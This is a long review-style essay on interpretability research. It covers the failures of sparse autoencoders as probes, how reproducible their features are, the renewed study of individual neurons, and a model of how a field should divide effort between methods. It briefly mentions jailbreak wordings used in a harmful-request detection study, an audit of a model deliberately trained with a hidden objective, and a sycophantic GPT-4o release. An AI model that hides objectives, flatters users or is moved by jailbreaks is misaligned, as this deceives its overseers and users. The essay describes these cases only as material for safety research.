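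*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies that used SAEs in language processing. This count shows that the method was popular, but not what share of interpretability research it took up. The yearly share of interpretability workshop papers that used SAEs would be a better measure. The staff estimates support calling SAEs one of the two largest agendas in interpretability, but not the stronger claim, sometimes heard, that the field did little else.

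### Harmful requests in unfamiliar wording

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind wanted a practical task on which SAEs might have an advantage, and chose detecting harmful requests. A linear probe uses every activation, so it can fit accidental quirks of its training examples. A probe that uses only a few SAE entries is less able to do this, and if those entries match real concepts, it should work better on unfamiliar prompts.

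The training set had 4,046 prompts. Some harmful requests came with jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get round a model's refusals. Some harmless prompts contained harmful text but asked only for something innocent, such as the number of words in it. For the 3,850 test prompts, the team used different datasets, different jailbreaks and different innocent tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals. The results, published in March 2025, were clear:

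- The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts.
- A probe that used a single SAE entry could not even fit the training examples.
- A probe that used about 20 entries fitted the training examples and worked on new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones.
- Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed about half the gap.

The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's rebuilt activations instead of the originals. This probe also did significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts, so the SAE must have lost some of the relevant information when it rebuilt the activations. The SAE was the worse tool for catching harmful requests, whether it missed a concept of harmful intent or the model has no such single concept.

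SAEs did help the team discover that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in trivial formatting, such as whether they ended in a bracket. The team removed these differences. This made the comparison slightly unfair to SAEs, because the linear probe might otherwise have relied on the formatting and failed later.

Smith and colleagues then cut back their basic research on SAEs, partly because other groups had found similar problems when using SAEs to remove knowledge from models or steer their behaviour.

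### Gains that disappeared

A month earlier, Kantamneni and colleagues had published a much broader test, with 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. They asked whether SAEs would help someone who already had the standard methods. For each task, they used one part of the data to pick the best of five standard methods and another part to measure its performance. Then they repeated this with SAE probes added to the options.

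SAE probes were the first choice on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding them made average performance slightly worse. They didn't meaningfully improve performance when training examples were scarce, when one answer was much rarer than the other, or when some labels were wrong. On eight tasks where the test examples differed systematically from the training ones, ordinary logistic regression generally did better.

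One of those eight tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". The team scored each detector by how often it ranked a text with the phrase above a text without it, so guessing would score 0.5. One SAE entry, labeled "mentions of living rooms", scored 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 when the team translated the text into French, because it responded only to the English words. Most people would have expected a higher score in French from that label.

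Anthropic researchers had earlier reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones on a single dataset. They had taken each entry's highest value anywhere in the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had read activations only at the last position. With that method, SAE probes won on only 2.2% of datasets. When Kantamneni and colleagues used the highest values on 60 of their datasets, the SAE win rate rose to 19.6%.

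But the SAE probes could now use the whole text, while the ordinary probes still saw only its last position, so the team built an ordinary probe that learns which positions to attend to. The SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. Without this last comparison, a researcher could have published a ninefold improvement.

Before this study, the team knew of only two papers reporting that SAEs did not help with a practical task. One was about separating facts about geography, and the other was about removing knowledge of bioweapons from a model. Both came out in autumn 2024, at least eleven months after *Towards Monosemanticity*.

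The team also compared the eight SAE designs and found that newer ones did slightly better as probes, but the trend was not statistically significant. So a year of competition to improve the designs had produced at most a small gain on this kind of task.

The two studies are not fully independent. They share two authors, and both relied mainly on Gemma Scope, so a flaw in those SAEs would have affected both. However, Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their core results with Llama Scope, which uses a different design and a different model, so a flaw in Gemma Scope is unlikely to explain their results.

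Later work on steering supports the same conclusion. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a benchmark for making a model answer in a chosen language. A simple method, which adds the difference between the average activations for different languages to the model's activations, scored 84.5. The same method applied to SAE entries scored 42.3. The two versions worked at different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap.

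### Autoencoders that were partly random

Comparisons with probes test the usefulness claim. In February 2026, Korznikov and colleagues tested the structure claim and checked whether the field's usual scores would reveal a failure.

Their first experiment used artificial activations. Each was a list of 100 numbers, the sum of about 20 features out of a possible 3,200. As in real models, some features were far more common than others, with frequencies ranging from about 6% of examples to about three in a million. Researchers normally have to guess how many entries an SAE should have and how many should be active at once, but here the team set both correctly, at 3,200 and 20. A feature counted as recovered if one of the entries pointed in nearly the same direction.

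All four designs rebuilt the activations fairly well, capturing about 71% of their variance. But BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, while TopK recovered 43%.

The features they recovered were almost all common ones, which helps to explain the good reconstruction. The most common 9% of features account for nearly 60% of all feature occurrences, so an SAE can score well while missing most of the dictionary. TopK found about five times as many features as the other designs but scored about the same, so someone choosing a design by its score would have had no reason to prefer it. The features that safety researchers most want to find, such as signs of deception, may well be rare.

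This is direct evidence against three popular designs, but not against SAEs in general. In an easier version, with all features equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them while BatchTopK recovered three out of 3,200. Even TopK depends on good settings. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite another experiment with artificial data in which it recovered 98.4% of the features when researchers allowed 20 active entries, and 23.4% when they allowed 50. Researchers know the right number of active entries for artificial data, but not for a language model.

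In their second experiment, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with deliberately handicapped ones on real language models, whose true features are unknown. In one handicapped version, the dictionary directions had to stay close to their random starting points throughout training. If high scores show that an SAE has learned the model's own directions, this version should have done badly.

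| Test | Fully trained SAE | Directions kept near random |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing with a single entry | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

For the interpretability test, a language model reads texts that strongly activate an entry and describes what they have in common. Another copy of the model then uses that description to predict which of 100 new texts activate the entry. The score is the share of texts it classifies correctly, so random guessing would give 0.50.

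Causal editing tests whether changing some entries changes one fact without changing others. For example, the researchers might replace some of the entries for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". If the edit is clean, the model places Paris in Japan but still answers that people there speak French.

The "near random" constraint allows more learning than its name suggests. The team required each direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A direction can meet this requirement and still have a similarity of 0.6 with a useful feature at right angles to the starting point. The SAE was also free to learn when to activate each direction.

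When the team froze the directions completely, explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58 in one comparison, and causal editing scores fell from a little over 0.7 to around 0.6. A third version froze the rule for activating entries instead, and only about 30% of its entries scored above 0.7 for interpretability. Probing was the only measure that barely declined. At one sparsity setting, the SAE with completely frozen directions scored 0.70, the same as the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that, among tens of thousands of entries, some will match almost any concept by chance.

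The second experiment is therefore better evidence about the tests than about SAEs. An SAE with largely random directions gets nearly the same interpretability score as a trained one, so a score of 0.90 has a likelihood ratio close to 1 for the claim that the directions are the model's own. For the same reason, the result can't show that the trained directions are wrong. Korznikov and colleagues say that their findings are "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

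A year earlier, Smith and colleagues had pointed out another weakness of the average interpretability score. Researchers usually pick entries at random and weight them equally. Suppose 99% of entries are clear but rarely active, and 1% are meaningless but active almost all the time. The average score will be excellent, but most of the entries active on an ordinary sentence may be meaningless.

### Do the same features come back?

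Even without knowing a model's true features, researchers can check an SAE by training a second one on the same model. If the features an SAE learns are the model's own, both SAEs should learn them. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points learned substantially different features.

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026), Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues asked whether more data would help. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million activations and matched each dictionary entry with its closest counterpart in an SAE trained on 500 million. A match was strict if the two entries had a cosine similarity above 0.7 both between their directions in the dictionary and between the directions that trigger them.

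| Training activations | Strict matches, BatchTopK | Strict matches, original design |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

More data clearly helped, but even with 50 million activations most entries had no strict match. Reconstruction was already close to its final level at 25 million, so here too a good score was weak evidence that researchers had found stable features. Looser matches can also be misleading. In one loosely matched pair, the entry from the smaller run responded to medical topics such as cancer, while the entry from the larger run responded to mathematical expressions and code.

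Because the runs used different amounts of data, these percentages do not show how well two identical runs would agree. They may also overstate the agreement. In two of the three example pairs the team printed, the matching entries had the same position number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the two runs had started from the same random numbers.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer a more encouraging explanation. They trained SAEs from many random starting points and separated the features that recurred across runs from those that did not. The stable features accounted for most of the SAEs' ability to reconstruct activations and predict concepts. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text.

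But Gerasimov and colleagues found that groups of unstable features from different runs often covered the same small set of possible directions, so the features were not just noise. Similarly, two people can describe the same flat field with different pairs of directions, such as north and east, or north-east and south-east. So researchers may be able to trust a group of features even when they can't trust any one feature in it.

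An interpretability paper that discusses a single striking SAE entry should therefore say whether the entry turns up again in another run.

### Searching for unknown concepts

By mid-2025 SAEs were going out of fashion, and several researchers argued that the reaction had gone too far. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) give the most specific defence in *Position*, which they presented at a leading machine-learning conference in 2026. They point out that in the tests SAEs failed, researchers already knew which concept they were interested in. Those researchers wanted to detect harmful intent, or make a model flatter its users less. With a known concept, a researcher can collect examples and train a probe, or ask the model in plain words. SAEs are also at a disadvantage because they lose information when they rebuild activations.

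An SAE's list of candidate concepts is useful, however, when the researcher doesn't know which concept to look for. Peng and colleagues cite a project that used SAEs to find concepts that predict engagement with headlines, and Anthropic's research on the steps a model takes internally to complete a poem or do arithmetic.

This distinction is sensible and fits DeepMind's experience, in which SAEs failed to detect harmful intent but revealed a formatting quirk that nobody had been looking for. However, Peng and colleagues drew it after seeing which results were positive and which were negative, so it needs testing on new cases. Another weakness is that they count relatives of the SAE as SAEs, and Anthropic's research on poems and arithmetic relied on one of these, the transcoder.

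At least one case complicates Peng's claim. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAEs to look for unknown problems in datasets, and found that in one collection, AI-written text tended to end with a full stop and human text with a space. They later found the same pattern without an SAE, by running an ordinary classifier over 2.8 million other positions in text and checking where it responded most strongly. They conceded that this method shows only the strongest pattern, whereas an SAE can separate several. A fair test of Peng's claim would compare the SAE's list of candidates with lists from other sources, such as a language model that has read the same headlines.

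Audits, in which investigators look for hidden problems in a model, are a natural use for a method that finds unknown concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues mention a 2024 project that used SAEs to find undesirable features in a preference model, which scores answers to train another model. In March 2025 Anthropic reported a harder test, in which its researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, using SAEs along with other techniques such as searching the training data. This is decent evidence that SAEs can contribute to an audit, but it doesn't show that the teams would have failed without them.

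agarriga calls the loss of interest "an overcorrection". Although SAEs still leave about a fifth of the variation in activations unexplained, researchers can measure how much this matters in any particular case. They treat the SAE's error as one more component of the model and check whether the behaviour they are studying depends on it. If it doesn't, they can have more confidence in an explanation based on the SAE's entries.

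agarriga also thinks that some of the damning results say more about the labels than about the SAEs. In early 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues had found that SAEs on a language model with random weights could get interpretability scores similar to those on a trained one. The language models that write the descriptions may simply be too vague to tell the difference, in which case better ones would help. This is plausible, but it can't explain the experiments with artificial activations, which involved no descriptions. agarriga admits that SAEs did not help with his own research, on networks small enough to analyse by hand.

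*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) defends the field as a whole and does not discuss SAEs. Potts has watched several unfashionable subjects, including neural networks, become central to AI, and is therefore reluctant to dismiss anything outright. There have been many such reversals, though we tend to forget the subjects that stayed unfashionable. On safety, Potts acknowledges that when a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody needed to look inside the model.

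### What the crowd contributed

The researchers who exposed the weaknesses of SAEs depended on the work of the people who had popularised them. Kantamneni and colleagues did not have to train SAEs for their main experiments, because DeepMind and others had released hundreds, and they could look up descriptions of individual entries on Neuronpedia. The Korznikov and Ghosh teams both used SAEBench, a shared set of tests that SAE researchers had built, and trained their SAEs with the same free software. Without the enthusiasm of 2024, few people would have had the tools or the experience to run these tests in 2025.

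Still, the order is worth noticing. The table shows how long each test took to appear.

| Test | Published | Months after *Towards Monosemanticity* |
|---|---|---|
| First two negative results on practical tasks | September and October 2024 | 11–12 |
| SAEs on a model with random weights | January 2025 | 15 |
| 113 classification tasks | February 2025 | 16 |
| Harmful requests in unfamiliar wording | March 2025 | 17 |
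| Partly random SAEs | February 2026 | 28 |

The two large comparisons with probes came quickly, about half a year after Gemma Scope. They needed good SAEs for fairly large models, and before the summer of 2024 few people outside the big laboratories had any. The delay before the last test in the table is harder to excuse. Each of its SAEs took about 12 hours to train on a single graphics processor, and interpretability researchers had known since 2018 how much a randomised comparison can reveal. In 2022, Sharkey and colleagues had also measured how many known features an SAE recovers. But studies of that kind typically used only about twice as many features as activations, while Korznikov and colleagues used 32 times as many, closer to the dictionaries that people were training in practice.

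In the meantime, researchers compared new designs largely on reconstruction. An observer in summer 2024 would have seen many capable people reporting steady progress on reconstruction scores, which turned out to be weak evidence of whether an SAE had found a model's features.

Researchers' departure from SAEs is no easier to interpret than their arrival. agarriga identifies the turning point as DeepMind's announcement that it was cutting back on SAE work. Smith and colleagues had written that SAEs were not useless and that some people should keep working on them, yet agarriga soon met researchers who said flatly that SAEs don't work. Anyone who had already read the DeepMind results should not have counted these departures as further evidence.

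## Individual neurons: an approach set aside in 2023 and taken up again in 2026

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) caught on partly because researchers had given up on the simpler approach of studying a network one neuron at a time. By 2023 most of them thought that each neuron mixed too many concepts to be interpreted, and that separating those concepts required training a second network. In 2026 several teams returned to neurons and found them much easier to interpret than the field had assumed. If those teams are right, researchers may have concentrated on SAEs because the field dropped a good method too early, as the doctors in Zollman's model do.

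### Why researchers gave up on neurons

The most famous mixed neuron, in an early image classifier called Inception v1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2020 Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues published another example from the same network, in which a car feature seemed to spread out over a set of dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature in a spare combination of neurons so that later layers could recover it. They introduced the idea of superposition to explain this.

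On this account, a network with more features than neurons represents unrelated features with the same neurons, and many ways of grouping them would work almost equally well. A researcher learns very little from finding that a neuron responds to both cats and cars, because the pairing is arbitrary.

Two measurements from 2023 seemed to confirm this. Bricken and colleagues had a rater score the neurons of their small language model from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not even guess what it did, while the typical SAE feature scored 12. A project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In its announcement that October, Anthropic wrote of "better units of analysis than individual neurons" (quoted in Willison, 2023, *8th October 2023*).

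Shone and Dunlap (2026) recall in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that researchers also set individual neurons aside because the way a model represents a concept seemed to change from layer to layer, and because single facts seemed to be spread over many neurons.

### Circuits built from neurons

A language model's neurons sit in a part of each layer called the MLP. Each neuron has a pattern that it responds to and a fixed direction that it adds to the layer's output when it is active. Leaving out any constant offset, the output is

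y = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

where each a is a neuron's activation and each w is its direction. An SAE rebuilds activations with a sum of the same form, so a layer of neurons is already a kind of dictionary. The dispute is about whether a person can make sense of its entries.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B model. They looked for circuits, which are small groups of units that together produce a behaviour. Their main task was subject–verb agreement. For example, the model should prefer "have" to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars".

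They ranked the neurons by their influence on this choice, kept the top few and set the rest to their average activation. With about 200 of the more than 450,000 neurons left unchanged, the model preferred the right verb almost as strongly as before. Setting only those 200 to their averages removed nearly all of the preference. Circuits made of SAE features were no smaller for the same accuracy.

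Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs mainly because researchers had measured the MLP's outputs, each of which mixes the contributions of thousands of neurons, instead of the activations of the neurons themselves. Using the activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap between neurons and SAEs by replacing integrated gradients with RelP, which borrows a rule from layer-wise relevance propagation and needs one backward pass instead of ten.

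Subject-verb agreement is a narrow task, but the researchers also found small sets of neurons for the steps in a harder one, such as going from a city to its state and then from the state to its capital. They could change the model's answer by changing those neurons.

### Transcoder features that are really neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared neurons with 13 published transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but approximate what a layer computes. They noticed that many transcoder features were near copies of neurons. Like a neuron, a transcoder feature has a pattern that triggers it and a direction that it adds. They call it a neuron feature if both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron.

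Neuron features usually make up a minority of the dictionary, but they are active more than ten times as often as other features. They account for over half of all feature activations in the later layers and are much rarer in the early layers.

Neuron features are also much more stable across training runs. In a dictionary of about 32,000 entries, 94% of them had a close match in a second transcoder trained from a different random start, compared with about 9% of the other features. With a million entries, the figures were 91% and about 1%. SAE researchers who found that two training runs gave different features may therefore have been looking largely at entries that correspond to no single part of the model. The table compares neurons and transcoders on other measures.

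| Measure | Which did better |
|---|---|
| Matching the model's predictions, after a small trained correction | Neurons |
| Rebuilding the layer's output | Transcoders |
| The 113 classification tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues | Neurons, or about equal |
| Having a unit for a particular pair of words | Transcoders |
| Interpretability of the strongest activations | About equal |
| Interpretability across all activations | Transcoders |

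For the first measure, Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in a layer and checked how much the model's next-word predictions changed. The predictions changed a lot at first, but after the team trained a single linear map to correct the layer's output, they changed less than with a transcoder. Reconstruction of the layer's output was still worse than with a transcoder, which suggests that some of what transcoders learn to reconstruct doesn't affect the model's behaviour. The comparison favours neurons, though, because the team trained the correction partly on this same measure, while transcoders usually learn to reconstruct outputs.

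The word-pair test shows that a neuron can detect something almost perfectly without specifically representing it, which matters to anyone who relies on probes. For each of 1,500 word pairs, the team picked the neuron and the transcoder feature that best detected the pair. The chosen neurons scored 0.988 on average, where guessing would score 0.5. The team then checked the text that activated each chosen unit most strongly. The transcoder feature was responding to the pair in 75.6% of cases, and the neuron in close to 0%.

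### Cammarata's working hypothesis

In October 2026 Cammarata, now at the AI company Goodfire, published the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he calls a working hypothesis. He thinks he and Olah misread their own example. No later layer recovers the car from the dog neurons, and he knows of no second published circuit of the right kind. *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that he now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape found in both cats and cars.

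His best evidence comes from retraining Inception v1. He and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original network. After making some ordinary improvements to the architecture, without changing the network's size or training data, he now finds 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. The number of neurons stayed the same, so this is a problem for the superposition account, in which neurons mix unrelated things because there are too few of them. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions represented broader concepts, such as cars of every kind, rather than mixing unrelated things.

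The evidence on language models is more limited. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves. He estimated that about 90% of the halves have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He warns that these figures depend on how many weak activations a researcher includes and on what counts as one job.

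That second choice matters. One of Cammarata's neurons first responded to the letters "iy". Later in training it also responded to "diy", and eventually to the full phrase "do it yourself", where those two letters never appear side by side. Cammarata calls this recursive generalisation and regards it as a branching but orderly process. A rater in 2023, who saw only the finished neuron, might have called it a mixture. Researchers can test Cammarata's account by saving copies of a model during training and checking whether each new response grows out of an earlier one. Such a test is useful because someone determined to find a connection between two topics usually can, much as researchers on depression could usually find some kind of stress that fitted the gene they were studying.

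Goodfire sells interpretability, so it benefits if customers believe models are easy to interpret. On the other hand, Cammarata is giving up a position he helped make famous.

### One model, then twenty-three

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-wrote, gives more systematic evidence. The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides many of its neurons into groups called experts and uses only a few experts for each piece of text. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

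Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they tested. Given only the description, another model predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage. This test was fairly easy because the passages that didn't activate the neuron were random text, and even a vague description such as "geography" would rule out most of it. A harder test was to write new text that would activate the neuron. This text activated the neurons more strongly than anything the team had observed in ten billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of ordinary text. They accept that some neurons really are mixed.

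All of the sparsity figures came from one model, so inneratom-ai (2026) measured 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. They measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose in the three other families of ordinary models, by factors of 1.4 to 6.1.

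Both trends are compatible with what Tigges and colleagues found. The falling share suggests that neurons become more specialised as models grow, but the rising number means that a complete explanation of one prediction gets longer, and 286,000 descriptions are too many for anyone to read to understand one word. Circuits like Arora's can be smaller because they explain a single choice, such as "have" over "has", and hold the rest of the model at its average.

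inneratom-ai also recalculated Goodfire's figure. The model has one expert that is always on, which Tigges and colleagues had left untouched. Counting its neurons, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. If a researcher ranks all the neurons together, 12% is enough.

Mixture-of-experts models may also make neurons look more specialised than they are. If a model sends mostly legal text to one expert, every neuron in that expert will seem to specialise in law. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a simple clustering method instead of by expert, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai had not yet run this check on the model that Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

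### What readable neurons would leave unexplained

Other critics doubt that readable neurons would amount to understanding. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarises reactions collected by MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts, who had defended interpretability research against its sceptics a year earlier, considers the essay little more than a hunch and says it does not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works, and thinks the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports Neel Nanda's objection that Cammarata uses the word "readable" too loosely.

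"Hunch" is a fair word for the audit of Qwen3-32B, but less fair for the retrained image networks, where Cammarata changed some things and held others fixed. Hilton's figure doesn't contradict the 90%, since a mechanic could name 90% of the parts in an engine without being able to explain why it stalls.

Goodfire's own researchers have measured part of that gap. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B for groups of up to 128 neurons that work together on many different prompts, and found thousands. One group of six neurons makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. When the team switched off almost all the other neurons in the same six layers, the prediction hardly changed.

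Yet these groups could explain the contribution of at least one layer for only 10.3% of new prompts. For at least twelve of the model's 32 layers, the figure was 3.3%. Shilov and colleagues don't know how much of the rest involves computations that small groups can't explain and how much their search missed. Many of the groups they found handle grammar, formatting and fixed phrases, which are not what safety researchers most want to understand.

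testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a related concern. Safety researchers want to explain and anticipate bad behaviour in unusual situations, and a description that works on ordinary text may fail there. The SAE entry for "living room" that missed the French phrase is a mild example of this.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to detect harmful text. Neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAEs also fell short of such classifiers. Neurons did about as well as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. They need no labels or training, so they could be worth using even where another method performs better.

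### Is there superposition after all?

A neuron can respond to unrelated inputs and still have a single effect on the model's output. Shone and Dunlap describe one that is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Like the cat-and-car neuron, it responds to unrelated inputs, but in both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Facts were spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

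That would not rule out superposition elsewhere. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. In Llama 3.1 8B, more than 450,000 neurons write to a residual stream of only 4,096 numbers. Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. If this is right, SAEs are still useful in the residual stream, which has no neurons of its own to interpret.

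Other results, however, suggest that individual neurons in ordinary models are hard to interpret. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model that can use only eight neurons per layer at a time, which forces each neuron to specialise. Its neurons scored 0.866 for interpretability, while those of an ordinary model that predicted text equally well scored 0.605, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. When the team trained an ordinary layer to imitate a sparse one, each ordinary neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse neurons.

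So compression can produce mixed neurons, but it is less clear that it does so in large models. The model in this experiment had five layers and was trained on children's stories, and the imitating layer had to copy features that it might not have developed by itself. The score of 0.605 is harder to dismiss, because that model was trained normally. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* also reports that neurons gave worse explanations than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, in AlexNet, an image classifier even older than Inception v1. Cammarata would presumably attribute that result to the old architecture.

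### Did the field give up too early?

Some of the early evidence was misleading. The car-and-dog circuit was a single example, and if Cammarata is right, it did not show superposition. The comparisons that made SAE circuits look much smaller used a poor baseline. The median score of 0 may well have been accurate, but it came from a one-layer model with 512 neurons, and researchers generalized it to models with hundreds of thousands.

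Models and tools have also changed. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the neurons of one mixture-of-experts model matched word pairs in 20.1% of cases, far above the level for ordinary models. AI agents can now run experiments on a neuron before describing it, while earlier systems mostly summarised a few pieces of text. In Zollman's model the abandoned treatment was better all along, whereas studying neurons may have been a worse method in 2023 than it is now. Running the 2026 audit on the 2023 model could test this.

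New tools explain only part of the delay. The larger of Arora's two improvements, the 100-fold one, just required measuring the neurons themselves. Anyone comparing SAE features with neurons could have done this as early as July 2024, when Llama 3.1 8B came out, but most people had stopped expecting neurons to do well.

The work on SAEs helped the later work on neurons. Arora and colleagues used published SAEs as their comparison and built on others' code for SAE circuits, and Shabalin and Piotrowski could not have found neuron features without transcoders to search. Keeping only the strongest activations is also how TopK SAEs work. But neither the retrained image networks nor the basic idea of checking what a neuron adds as well as what activates it came from work on SAEs.

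Some researchers continued to study neurons. Tigges and colleagues cite such studies from 2021, 2022, 2024 and 2025, so the field kept some of the diversity that Zollman's doctors lose. In mid-2024, the shortage of people working on neurons was weak evidence against the approach, because many of those who had left were relying on the same few results.

### The next crowd

Neurons now have many of the attractions that SAEs had in 2024. Studying them takes even less compute, because there is no second network to train. *Media Monitor* quotes a researcher calling Cammarata's essay the most important AI paper of the year. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

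The favourable papers come from roughly three groups, so they are also less independent than their number suggests. Cammarata is an author of the companion paper, which shares another author with the study of neuron groups, and all three papers come from Goodfire. Shabalin and Shone worked through Anthropic's fellowship programme, and Piotrowski and Dunlap are at Anthropic. The third group is Arora's team, from the research laboratory Transluce and Stanford University. All three groups used Llama models for at least some of their work. Their agreement is still some evidence for the approach, particularly since Anthropic had done more than anyone to popularise SAEs.

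Criticism has come much faster this time. The study of 23 models appeared 18 days after the paper it checked, while the first large comparison of SAEs with probes took sixteen months to appear. inneratom-ai plan to test the 90% figure next by labelling neurons themselves. The result would be most informative if the labellers also saw some random directions, without knowing which were which.

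## How AI safety research should divide its effort between methods

Even if neurons now look more promising than sparse autoencoders (SAEs), it may be better for some interpretability researchers to keep working on SAEs. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists who want to know the structure of a very important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs of it, or they can guess and build toy models. Everyone agrees that a chemist is more likely to succeed with X-rays, so every chemist uses them, and they still haven't found the structure. Each chemist chose sensibly, but the group would have done better if a few had built models.

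Laudan distinguishes accepting a theory from pursuing it, which seems to explain how a chemist can believe X-ray methods are more likely to succeed and still spend the day building models. Kitcher replies that a chemist working alone would have no reason to build models, because that approach will probably fail. Building them makes sense only for someone who belongs to a community and wants it to succeed.

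### Twenty teams and two methods

Kitcher gives each method a return function, which is the chance that the method succeeds if n people work on it. The chance rises with n towards a ceiling that no amount of staff can raise. Suppose that 20 teams can choose between two methods:

chance that A works with n teams = 0.6 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

chance that B works with n teams = 0.3 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ)

Method A can reach at most 60%, and method B at most 30%. Each new team closes a tenth of the remaining gap for A and a fifth for B.

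If all 20 teams work on method A, it has a 52.7% chance of success, and the twentieth team contributes only 0.8 percentage points of that. If this team moved to method B, B would have a 6% chance. Assuming the methods succeed or fail independently, B's success matters only in the 48% of cases where A fails, so the move adds 2.9 points to the chance that at least one method succeeds and subtracts 0.8.

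| Teams on A | Teams on B | Chance that at least one method works |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 52.7% |
| 19 | 1 | 54.8% |
| 17 | 3 | 57.3% |
| 15 | 5 | 58.2% |
| 13 | 7 | 57.8% |
| 10 | 10 | 55.4% |
| 0 | 20 | 29.7% |

The best split puts 15 teams on A and five on B, but any split with three to eight teams on B comes within a percentage point of it.

The size of the field matters more. For two methods that respond equally quickly to extra staff, Kitcher derives the best number of workers for the more promising one:

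n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

Here N is the total number of workers, p₁ and p₂ are the two ceilings, and k measures how quickly the methods respond to added workers. With the same ceilings as before and k = 0.1, a field of 20 should put about 13 workers on the better method. A field of six should put everyone on it, because even the sixth worker adds more there than the first would add to the other method.

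### Methods that fail together

The second method helps less if it tends to fail when the first one does. Suppose that neither A nor B can work unless the same assumption is true, but that each has the same overall chance of working as before, so that only the overlap between their failures changes.

| Chance that the shared assumption is true | Best split | Chance of success | Gain over putting everyone on A |
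|---|---|---|---|
| No shared assumption | 15 and 5 | 58.2% | 5.5 points |
| 80% | 15 and 5 | 55.8% | 3.1 points |
| 70% | 16 and 4 | 54.2% | 1.5 points |
| 60% | 20 and 0 | 52.7% | none |

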